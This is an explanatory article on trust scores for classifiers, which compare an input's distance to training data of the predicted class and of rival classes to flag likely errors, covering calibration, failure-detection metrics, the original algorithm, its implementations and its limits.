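# Trust Scores: Checking a Classifier's Predictions Against Nearby Training Data

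## Why a classifier's own confidence may not reveal its mistakes

A trust score is a number that indicates how far one can rely on a single prediction of a trained classifier. It compares the new input's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from examples of any other class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* as an alternative to the classifier's own confidence. Unrelated measures have the same or similar names, such as the "trustworthiness score" of Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, which checks detections of people for faces, palms and legs.

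A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. It will be wrong on some of the unlabelled inputs it is later used on, and its error rate on test data does not show which ones. A hospital using an image classifier, for example, has to decide for each scan whether to accept the prediction or send the scan to a doctor. Failure detection is the task of ranking or flagging predictions to separate the wrong ones from the right ones.

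The obvious source of help is the classifier itself. The last layer of a neural network produces one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its softmax confidence, also called maximum softmax probability or maximum class probability. It requires no extra computation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the standard baseline for failure detection. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the paper's network had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 80%. The digit classifier even classified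 pure random noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. Yet wrong predictions still tended to have lower confidence than right ones, so confidence was quite informative for ranking predictions even though its values were misleading.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is well calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

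$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network was close to calibrated on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one of their runs, the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse, with test error falling from 29% to 27%.

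A model's calibration doesn't determine how well its confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) shows this with a simulation. Two models give identical predictions on 10,000 cases, and each prediction has its own probability $x$ of being right, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Model 1 reports exactly $x$ as its confidence. Model 2 reports $0.9 + 0.1x$, so its confidence never drops below 90% although half its predictions are wrong. The calibration errors are 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. But the error AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, is 0.82 for both. Both models rank the cases in the same order, so referring the least certain fifth would select the same cases with either one.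 Model 1 reaches only 0.82 even though its confidence equals the true probability of being right, because a prediction with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong three times in ten, and no score computed in advance can identify which three.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine a stock-market model that is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 for every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because every prediction gets the same score. A second model is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.4, yet an investor who acts only on predictions scored 0.6 will never lose money.

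Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, does little for failure detection. The method divides all logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Practitioners choose $T$ using labelled data held out from training, and a $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe it as the most popular method for calibrating classifiers and prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class. A $T$ above 1 therefore lowers the classifier's confidence in its errors without correcting them.

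Whether the errors move in the ranking depends on the number of classes. With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

With two classes, a larger gap between the class scores gives a higher confidence at any temperature, so changing the temperature cannot change how inputs rank by confidence. The ranking can change when there are three or more classes. For example, one input might have class probabilities of 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13, and another 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Applying a temperature of 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. The top probabilities become 0.54 and 0.57, so the second input now has the higher confidence.

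Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that temperature scaling only moves the rejection threshold, which is strictly true only for two classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that this order-preserving kind of calibration rarely changes the ranking, and that only calibrators with access to richer features improved it meaningfully. But Galil and colleagues tested 523 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, and found that temperature scaling usually improved the error AUROC. This is likely because the leftover probability can be spread across a thousand classes in many ways, which leaves much more room for swaps like the one above. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, choose the temperature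 that gives the best ranking on held-out data, regardless of calibration.

With only a few classes, then, it is fair to assume that temperature scaling barely affects failure detection. Jiang and colleagues left calibrated confidence out of their comparisons, arguing that calibration typically keeps the ranking "at least in the binary case". That omission is harder to defend on a task with a hundred classes. But whatever the number of classes, dividing the logits by $T$ adds no new evidence about an input that the network has confidently misclassified.

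### How to measure failure detection

Suppose a classifier has made ten predictions and we know which are correct. The table sorts them by softmax confidence. In each row, coverage is the share of predictions accepted if we accept everything down to that row, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted.

| Softmax confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 10% | 0 |
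| 0.98 | correct | 20% | 0 |
| 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 |
| 0.95 | correct | 40% | 1/4 |
| 0.92 | correct | 50% | 1/5 |
| 0.88 | correct | 60% | 1/6 |
| 0.81 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 |
| 0.74 | correct | 80% | 2/8 |
| 0.66 | correct | 90% | 2/9 |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 |

The average confidence is 0.84 and the accuracy is 0.70, so this classifier is overconfident. This doesn't affect any of the measures below, because they use only the order of the rows. They can therefore be used to compare softmax confidence with a score that is not a probability, such as a ratio of distances.

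Error AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong prediction, in which the correct prediction has the higher confidence. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 such pairs. Two correct predictions rank above the wrong one at 0.97, five above the one at 0.81, and all seven above the one at 0.52. So 14 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, which gives an error AUROC of 0.67. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

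**AUPR-Error** is the area under the precision-recall curve when predictions are flagged as errors from the bottom of the list upwards. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors caught. The first prediction flagged is an error, so precision starts at 1. The second error comes at the fourth flag (2/4) and the third at the eighth (3/8). Averaging these three precisions, which gives 0.63, is a common way to compute the area. A random order would be expected to score roughly the error rate, 0.30 here, so the score means little without that base rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier shows why AUPR-Error is useful alongside AUROC. Its softmax confidence had an error AUROC of 0.97 but an AUPR-Error of only 0.48, against a base rate of 0.017. When errors are that rare, even a good ranking flags many correct predictions along with them.

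The **false positive rate at 95% true positive rate** is the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold is low enough to accept at least 95% of the correct ones. Lower is better. With only seven correct predictions, the threshold must accept all seven, so it is set at 0.66. It then also accepts two of the three errors, a rate of 67%. The same measure is used in detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports reducing the rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. Bernhardt and colleagues use 80% instead of 95%, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

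Plotting the last column of the table against the third gives the **risk-coverage curve**. The area under it (AURC) is roughly the average of the last column, 0.20 here. A lower area is better, but it usually can't reach zero. Even if the three errors had been ranked last, the area would have been 0.065, because full coverage has to include them. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the actual curve and this ideal one the selective classification gap. The area also falls when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, even if the ranking doesn't improve, so Bernhardt and colleagues avoid it when comparing scores across different models. It is safer to use when every score refers to the same predictions of the same classifier.

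### Judging a prediction by its neighbours before 2018

Softmax confidence can mislead for a reason unrelated to calibration: it reflects where an input falls relative to the boundaries between classes, with no direct check on whether any training example was nearby. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, prove that multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 always raises the top softmax value, provided one class is ahead. They also multiplied the pixel values of an ImageNet photograph. Confidence was 0.88 at 0.7 times the original values, 0.92 at the original values and 0.97 at 1.3 times, although the scaling added no evidence for the class. The proof does not strictly cover scaling pixels, because constant terms inside a deep network can keep the logits from changing in proportion. The paper suggests checking how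 close the input lies to the points of each class.

That idea was already fifteen years old. Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2002), in *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, worked in what became conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guaranteed error rates to predictions. They try out each possible label on a new example and compute how strange the example would be if it had that label:

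$$\text{strangeness} = \frac{\text{sum of distances to the } k \text{ nearest examples with that label}}{\text{sum of distances to the } k \text{ nearest examples with other labels}}$$

With $k = 1$, their usual setting, this is the reciprocal of the trust score's ratio, except that Jiang and colleagues first discard isolated training points. Proedrou and colleagues convert the strangeness into a p-value, the proportion of examples at least as strange as the new one, and predict the label with the largest p-value. Their "confidence" is one minus the second-largest p-value, and their "credibility" is the largest. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) shows why both numbers are useful, with an example that takes its strangeness values from a support vector machine. A handwritten 6 was classified as a 4 with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%, which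 means that all the other digits looked unlikely, but 4 did too. The trust score is a single number and has no guaranteed error rate. However, it can assess a prediction from any classifier without changing it, whereas Proedrou and colleagues use their ratio to make the prediction as well as to assess it.

Subramanya and colleagues also kept the network's predicted label. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the logits of each class's training examples, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class. On adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, softmax confidence was higher than on the clean image in 5,795 cases, while the density-based confidence was higher in 2,214. The two measures behaved similarly on blurred ImageNet photographs. The trust score also compares classes, but it uses distances to actual training points, so it doesn't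 assume that a class has a particular shape.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, came closer still. They represent each image by the activations of the network's next-to-last layer and find its $k$ nearest training examples there. Each neighbour at distance $d$ gets a weight $e^{-d}$, and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours with the predicted label. Like the trust score, it sets the predicted class against its rivals using distances to labelled training data. The results carried a warning:

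| Network trained on CIFAR-100 | Error AUROC, softmax confidence | Error AUROC, distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.789 |
| Training with an added distance term | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 0.844 | 0.843 |

The distance score came out behind on the ordinary network. It came out ahead after Mandelbaum and Weinshall added a term to the training objective that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. With adversarial training, it came out even on this dataset and clearly ahead on STL-10. The usefulness of distances depends on the space in which they are measured, and a network trained only to classify may not provide a good one. This matters for the trust score because it is applied to an existing classifier without changing how that classifier was trained.

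Papernot and McDaniel (2018) published *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, which searches for neighbours at every layer of the network, a few months before the trust score appeared. They point out that a network may be uncertain between two labels because the input is ambiguous or because it resembles nothing in the training data, and that softmax probabilities do not distinguish these cases. Their method finds the 75 nearest training examples at each layer, counts those whose label differs from a candidate label, and sums the counts across layers. It then compares this total with the totals for several hundred held-out examples to compute a credibility score, following Proedrou and colleagues. On inputs that were geometrically distorted or came from outside the training classes, credibility was below 10%, while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%.

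Like Papernot and McDaniel's method, the trust score uses training labels as evidence and can look for neighbours inside the network. Jiang and colleagues note the similarity, and they found that later layers generally gave better scores. But they use one representation at a time and measure how far away the classes are, whereas Papernot and McDaniel count how many neighbours disagree. The trust score also doesn't need access to the network's layers, since it can measure distances between the raw inputs.

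## How a trust score is computed

The calculation has two parts. The first cleans up the labelled training data and only has to run once. The second scores each new prediction. It needs only the predicted class from the classifier, so it works even with a commercial service that returns nothing but a label.

### Removing isolated training points

A distance to the nearest training point can depend entirely on one stray example, which may be mislabelled or simply odd. Jiang and colleagues therefore discard the most isolated points of each class before measuring anything. Take a class with $n$ training points. For each point $x$, find the smallest ball centred on $x$ that contains at least $k$ points of the class, counting $x$ itself. Its radius is

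$$r_k(x) = \min\{\,r : \text{the ball of radius } r \text{ around } x \text{ contains at least } k \text{ points of the class}\,\}$$

Points in crowded regions have small radii and isolated points have large ones. The algorithm then finds the smallest cutoff $\varepsilon$ such that at most $\alpha n$ of the radii are larger than it, and keeps the points with $r_k(x) \le \varepsilon$. These points form the class's high-density set, an estimate of the region where examples of the class are most concentrated. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ removes about the most isolated 5% of each class, regardless of how many of its labels are wrong, while $\alpha = 0$ removes no points.

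### The ratio

Now take a new input $x$ for which the classifier predicts class $\hat{y}$. Write $H_c$ for the high-density set of class $c$, and $d(x, H_c)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest point in that set. Then

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat{y}}\, d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{\hat{y}})}$$

A score above 1 means that the nearest remaining training point belongs to the predicted class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, would make the same prediction. A score below 1 means that it would predict another class, and a score of exactly 1 is a tie. For any input, at most one possible prediction can score above 1.

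The score can be zero or any positive number. A score of 2 means that the nearest rival class is twice as far from the input as the predicted class is. It doesn't mean that such predictions are right two times out of three.

### A worked example

Suppose class A has training points at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), plus a stray at (5,4). Class B has points at (5,5), (6,5), (5,6) and (6,6). A new input lies at (4.5,4), and the classifier predicts A.

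Without filtering, the nearest A point is the stray, at a distance of 0.5. The nearest B point is (5,5), at a distance of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 1.118$. The score is $1.118/0.5 = 2.24$, which looks reassuring but depends on a single training example.

Now filter with $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Since each point counts itself, the radius is just the distance to the nearest other point of the same class:

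| Training points | Radius |
|---|---|
| The four A points near the origin | 1 |
| The stray A point at (5,4) | 5 |
| All four B points | 1 |

Class A has five points, so $\alpha n = 1$ and one radius may exceed the cutoff. The smallest cutoff that allows this is 1, so the stray point is removed. Class B keeps all its points. The nearest remaining A point is (1,1), at a distance of 4.61, and the score falls to $1.118/4.61 = 0.24$. If the classifier had predicted B instead, the score would have been the reciprocal, 4.12.

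The score of 0.24 is better than 2.24 if the stray was really a B that someone mislabelled, because the stray made the score misleadingly high. If the stray was a rare but genuine A, 2.24 is better, because the filter has discarded the best evidence available about this input. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases because it only uses distances. A stray from a rival class has the opposite effect and lowers the scores of correct predictions near it.

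### Two implementations

Google (2018) published the authors' Python code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as archived, with its last change in March 2023. Seldon offers an extended version in Alibi, its Python library for explaining model predictions. Alibi also returns the closest rival class, so a human reviewer can see what the input might be instead. According to the release notes for Alibi's *v0.9.6* (2024), Seldon switched the library in January 2024 from the permissive Apache licence to the Business Source License, which generally restricts production use. The authors' code is still under the Apache licence.

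Both implementations depart from the published algorithm in ways that can change a score considerably. By default, neither filters the training data, because both set $\alpha$ to zero and the filter type to none. Seldon's *alibi.confidence.trustscore* lists these defaults for Alibi. Raising $\alpha$ has no effect unless the user also turns on the filter.

### Choosing k and α

Jiang and colleagues used $k = 10$ throughout. The value of $k$ determines how large a cluster of outliers can be before it no longer looks isolated. If nine mislabelled examples lie close together, far from the rest of their supposed class, a ball around any of them must reach the main group to include a tenth point, so all nine have large radii. Ten such examples would look like a dense region and would probably be kept. A larger $k$ removes larger clusters of outliers, but it may also remove small genuine subgroups.

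The paper and the authors' code count a point as one of its own $k$ neighbours. Alibi excludes the point, as Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore* shows, so its setting of 10 corresponds to $k = 11$ in the paper. This makes little difference unless a class is very small.

Jiang and colleagues tried negative powers of two (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) for $\alpha$ and chose among them by cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside part of the training data and testing on it. For each value, they flagged the predictions with the lowest trust scores and measured what share of them were wrong. They set the fraction flagged to the classifier's error rate, so if the classifier was right 90% of the time, they flagged the lowest 10%. The number of flags then equals the number of errors, so precision and recall are the same, and with a perfect score, the flagged predictions would be exactly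 the errors.

This tunes $\alpha$ for one threshold. A hospital whose doctors can review only 2% of its scans would do better to tune it at 2%. Tuning also requires some classifier errors. A large network may make almost none on its training data, so the data set aside for tuning should be new to the classifier as well.

One reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues asked which values of $\alpha$ they had chosen, and another asked how sensitive the method was to $k$. In the paper, they write that the procedure "was not very sensitive" to either, but they give no figures. On the four image datasets, they skipped the filter to save time and found that tuning $\alpha$ did not help. That is plausible for large datasets, where one stray among thousands of training points affects only the few inputs that land closest to it. The worked example is extreme because the stray is the only A point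 for some distance around.

### Filtering by the neighbours' labels

Jiang and colleagues mention another way to clean the data, by removing points whose neighbours mostly have other labels. They included this method in their code but did not test it.

Points in the worked example can be ranked by the share of their five nearest neighbours that have the same label. The neighbours are training points from either class and include the point itself. The stray A at (5,4) is the only A among its five, while each B point has four B's and each of the other A points has five A's. The stray would therefore rank last and be removed first.

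Neither implementation ranks the points this way. For every point, Google's code computes the share of neighbours belonging to each class. It pools all these shares, including the zeros, takes the $\alpha$-percentile of the pool as its cutoff, and keeps a point if its share for any class reaches the cutoff. At least one share nearly always does, and with two classes and $\alpha$ up to 0.5, the filter cannot remove any points. It can also duplicate points, because it adds a copy for every class whose share reaches the cutoff. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it would keep two copies of each of the nine points in the worked example, including the stray.

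Seldon fixed the duplication but not the ranking. Alibi's version ranks each point by its largest share, whichever class that share belongs to. The stray's largest share is 0.8, for class B. The genuine B points also get 0.8, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ the filter again removes nothing. In general, this version removes points from regions where the classes mix and keeps a mislabelled example deep inside another class. Seldon's *TrustScores* documentation describes the filter as removing the points with the most class disagreement, which readers could easily take to mean disagreement with the point's own label. Anyone who wants a filter of that kind would have to write it, but it takes only a few lines.

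### Other ways to measure the distance to a class

The paper defines the score with the nearest point of each class, but Jiang and colleagues note that the $k$-th nearest point or the class centroid (the average of its points) could take its place. This $k$ is separate from the one in the filter. Both implementations in fact use the second-nearest point. Google's code offers no choice, while Alibi has a setting that starts at 2 and gives the paper's definition when set to 1. Alibi can also average the distances to the first $k$ points. For the new input at (4.5,4), the options give these scores:

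| Distance to a class | Score with the stray | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point (the paper) | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| Second-nearest point (both implementations) | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Average of the two nearest | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Centroid | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Only the paper's definition gives a score above 1, and only when the stray is present. Using the second-nearest point is itself a crude outlier filter, because a lone stray can be second-nearest only if another point of its class is closer. Two strays side by side would get past this filter. Using the second-nearest point also requires at least two points in every class, and it gives less credit to an input that closely matches exactly one training example.

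The mismatch makes it harder to tell which version of the score published results used. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, describe the trust score as a ratio of nearest-neighbour distances, but they ran the official code for the methods they compared, so their figures are presumably for the second-nearest version.

Using a centroid takes little memory and computation because each class is stored as a single point, but that point can misrepresent the class. If a class has two equally sized clusters, around (0,0) and (10,0), its centroid is at (5,0), where the class may have no examples. Both implementations use the Python library scikit-learn for searching. Its guide, *Nearest Neighbors*, warns that centroids work badly for classes that are not convex or that differ greatly in spread.

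*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used an even simpler distance, measuring how far each CIFAR-10 image lay from the centroid of its predicted class in standardised features from inside the network. This distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.92 for softmax confidence. Gogulapati points out that it doesn't account for classes with several clusters and is not the trust score. It also isn't compared with the distance to any other class, so an unusual but unambiguous image scores as badly as one that lies between two classes. The result is a reason for caution about centroids, but it doesn't show how well a ratio of centroid distances would have worked.

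### Scoring the training data

Under the paper's definition, trust scores computed on the training data are useless for choosing a threshold. A training point that survived the filter is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so its score only shows whether the prediction matched the label. If the classifier predicts the point's label, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. If it predicts any other label, the numerator is zero and so is the score.

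Both implementations add $10^{-12}$ to the denominator. This prevents division by zero, but for ordinary distances a score that would have been infinite is still around a trillion. Using the second-nearest point in each class helps more, which may be why the code uses it. It skips the training point itself, which is its own nearest neighbour. The comparison is still uneven because the point's own class is represented by its nearest other member and each rival class by its second-nearest member, which favours predictions that match the label. Exact duplicates in the training data can still produce a zero distance.

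Scoring data that wasn't used to build the high-density sets is safer. Google's evaluation script splits each dataset in half, fits the score on one half and applies it to the other. Even then, a new input can exactly match training examples, especially in a table with few columns. The resulting score is enormous, and even one will badly distort an average, though it won't harm a ranking.

### Units

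Distances depend on the units of the features, so changing the units can change the trust score even when the input and the classifier stay the same. Suppose the first coordinate in the worked example is a length in centimetres. Converting it to millimetres multiplies it by ten. Without filtering, the nearest A point is then 5 away and the nearest B point 5.10, so the paper's score drops from 2.24 to 1.02. Converting the second coordinate instead raises the score to 20.

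Seldon's *TrustScores* warns that neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales, but Alibi does not rescale features itself. The evaluation script for the original trust score paper doesn't rescale them either. Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to Iris*, a worked example using measurements of iris flowers, starts by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It computes both from the whole dataset, including the test flowers. In real use, they should come from the training data alone, and every new input has to go through the same conversion. Standardising keeps the choice of units from affecting the score, but it also gives an irrelevant feature as much weight as an important one.

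### Storage and search time

Computing a trust score requires the training points, or at least the ones that survived the filter, to be available wherever the classifier is used. If those points are patient records, keeping them there may be a bigger obstacle than the disk space they need. For $N$ points with $D$ features, the system must store $N \times D$ numbers, plus any conversion applied to the features. Both implementations also build a k-d tree for each class, a structure that divides the space into nested boxes so that a search can skip most of them. Alibi stores another copy of the data with each tree.

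Xiong and colleagues say that ImageNet with 256 features per image takes less than 300 MB, which looks too low. Their count of 1.2 million images gives 307 million numbers, which take up about 1.2 GB at the usual four bytes each, or 2.5 GB at the equally usual eight. That is still manageable on a server, though perhaps not on a phone.

Filtering requires finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of every training point, but only once. Scoring a new input requires a search in every class, because any class might be the closest rival. Checking every training point takes time proportional to $D \times N$, for $N$ points with $D$ features. According to scikit-learn's documentation, a k-d tree reduces this to roughly $D \log N$ when there are fewer than about 20 features. With many more features, the search has to examine nearly all the tree's boxes and can be slower than checking every point. The library's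 automatic setting therefore checks every point when there are more than 15 features. Both trust score implementations build k-d trees regardless of the number of features, so they don't benefit from this setting.

For the larger image datasets, Jiang and colleagues compressed the features taken from network layers to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They report similar performance. They add that an approximate search, which occasionally misses the true nearest neighbour, would also work.

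Xiong and colleagues timed the neighbour search for their own method, which looks up several neighbours in every class. The search took 46 seconds on a CPU and 14 seconds on a GPU for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about 4.6 and 1.4 milliseconds per image. In their test, a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, took 47 seconds to classify the same number of images. A ResNet-18 can process small images far faster in large batches on a GPU, so the search may take up a larger share of the total time than these figures suggest.

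*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* also estimates that moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would increase the query time only about 1.3 times, because the logarithm of $N$ grows slowly. But the paper's formula adds up the time for one search per class, so going from ten classes of 5,000 images to a thousand classes of 1,200 increases the total about 83 times. The paper notes that the classes can be searched in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work. Logarithmic search time is also an optimistic assumption for features with hundreds of dimensions. But for a table with a dozen columns and a handful of classes, the search time is negligible.

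## What a low score reveals, and which errors it misses

A trust score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered training data would choose another class. The score therefore serves as a second check on the prediction, and its distance from 1 indicates how strongly the filtered data support or contradict that prediction.

With two classes, the score splits neatly into these two parts. Let $m$ be the distance to the farther class divided by the distance to the nearer one, so that $m \ge 1$. Then

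$$\text{trust score} = \begin{cases} m & \text{if the classifier predicts the nearer class} \\ 1/m & \text{if it predicts the farther class} \end{cases}$$

The classifier's prediction only determines whether the score is $m$ or $1/m$. Everything else comes from the training data.

The trust score's usefulness depends on how accurate the neighbour classifier is and how often it makes the same mistakes as the model. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper by Jiang and colleagues, asked how the score's performance related to the neighbour classifier's. The paper's main text doesn't give the neighbour classifier's accuracy, but we can answer much of the question by simple counting.

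### How many flags are right

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and we flag every one with a trust score below 1. The table gives three hypothetical cases.

| Case | Model accuracy | Neighbour accuracy | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90% | 85% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% |
| Better model | 99% | 95% | 6 of 10 | 44 of 990 | 12% |
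| Ordinary model, mostly shared errors | 90% | 85% | 10 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 14% |

For the ordinary model, a flagged prediction is four times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but it is still more likely to be right than wrong. Replacing the model's label with the neighbour classifier's would therefore be a mistake. Since the neighbour classifier is 85% accurate, it must be right on 40 of the 60 flagged errors and choose a different wrong class on the other 20. Switching labels would correct those 40 predictions but make 90 correct ones wrong. Sending all 150 flagged predictions to a doctor who is always right would raise the accuracy from 90% to 96%.

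With only two classes, exactly one classifier is right whenever the model and the neighbour classifier disagree. These disagreements are the flagged predictions, so the model's accuracy minus the neighbour classifier's accuracy equals the number of correct predictions flagged minus the number of errors flagged, divided by the total number of predictions. If the model is more accurate than the neighbour classifier, more than half the flags must be false alarms.

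The score adds less to the better model. That model makes only 10 errors, while the neighbour classifier still makes 50, most of which become false alarms. A doctor would have to review about eight flagged cases to find one error, compared with two or three for the ordinary model. Reviewing all 50 flags would raise the accuracy from 99% to 99.6%. Even the assumption that the score still catches 60% of the errors is generous, because the few inputs that a very good model gets wrong are often difficult ones, which a neighbour classifier is likely to get wrong too.

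The ranking doesn't get worse when precision falls in this way. Treated as a two-valued score, the flag has an error AUROC of 0.75 for the ordinary model and 0.78 for the better one. In the last row it is 0.52, close to chance, although both accuracies are the same as in the first row. To tell whether a trust score will be useful, one therefore has to know how often the two classifiers make the same mistake, as well as how accurate each is. These shared mistakes are easy to count on labelled data that neither classifier has used.

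Experiments show a similar pattern. Jiang and colleagues found that the score's advantage over the model's own confidence shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, measured average precision with the correct predictions as the items to be found, so a random ranking would score roughly the model's accuracy:

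| Classifier | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on digits, 5 training iterations | 16% | 0.178 | 0.996 |
| Same network, 200 iterations | 93% | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, 1 pass through the training data | 21% | 0.514 | 0.654 |
| Same network, 30 passes | 51% | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Same network, 100 passes | 54% | 0.803 | 0.863 |

The advantage is very large for the barely trained digit network and very small for the trained one. On CIFAR-100, it shrinks and then grows again between 30 and 100 passes. For a support vector machine that was right on 15% of the digits, the trust score had an average precision of only 0.106, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The score uses nothing from a classifier except its predicted labels, and distances to the same kind of training data had worked almost perfectly for an equally poor network.

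### Errors that the score exposes

The trust score works best when the classifier makes a confident mistake on an input well inside another class's region. In the worked example, with the stray point removed, an input at (5.5,5.5) lies in the middle of the four B points. The nearest B point is 0.71 away and the nearest A point is 6.36 away. If the classifier predicts A, the trust score is 0.11, however high the softmax confidence.

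Models make mistakes like this when they are too simple for the data or when their training has gone wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) gives the example of a logistic regression that has to separate two concentric rings. The model can only draw a straight boundary, so it systematically mislabels a large part of the data. The paper does not apply the trust score to this example, but the score should work well on it, because the nearest training points would usually have the right label. A nearest-neighbour classifier can follow a curved boundary without any training.

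### Errors that it misses

Where classes overlap, the score has little to work with. Imagine a region in which two classes are equally common and their training points are scattered at random. Half of all predictions there are wrong, whichever class the model predicts. Under the paper's definition, the chance that a prediction in this region gets a trust score above $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + t^D}$$

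where $D$ is the number of dimensions. With a single feature, a quarter of these predictions score above 3, although they are no better than coin flips. With ten features, the chance of scoring above 3 is about 1 in 59,000, and nearly all the scores are close to 1. The score then does at least mark the whole region as doubtful, but it still can't tell which predictions are wrong.

Rajendran and LeVine compared the trust score with the model's own confidence on overlapping classes, using one feature and a logistic regression. At 50% overlap, average precision was 0.948 for the trust score and 0.960 for the model's confidence. At 75% overlap, it was 0.823 and 0.862. The trust score probably did worse because it jumps up and down with the positions of individual training points, while the model's confidence changes smoothly along the feature. The guarantee that Jiang and colleagues prove covers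 only whether a prediction agrees with the best possible classifier. Even that classifier makes errors where classes overlap, so a prediction can agree with it and still be wrong.

Trust scores also miss errors when the training data contain too many wrong labels for the filter to remove. Suppose a clinic has recorded hundreds of harmless growths as malignant. A model that has learned from these labels to classify such growths as malignant will get high scores for its wrong predictions, while a model that still classifies them correctly will get low scores.

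The trust score can also be unreliable for rare classes. Rajendran and LeVine removed 95% of the training images for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which left 250 images in each. Neither softmax confidence nor the trust score then ranked the predictions on those classes reliably. An image from a rare class will often have its nearest neighbour in a common class because the common class has twenty times as many images. The model has learned from the same unbalanced data, so it is likely to make the same mistake.

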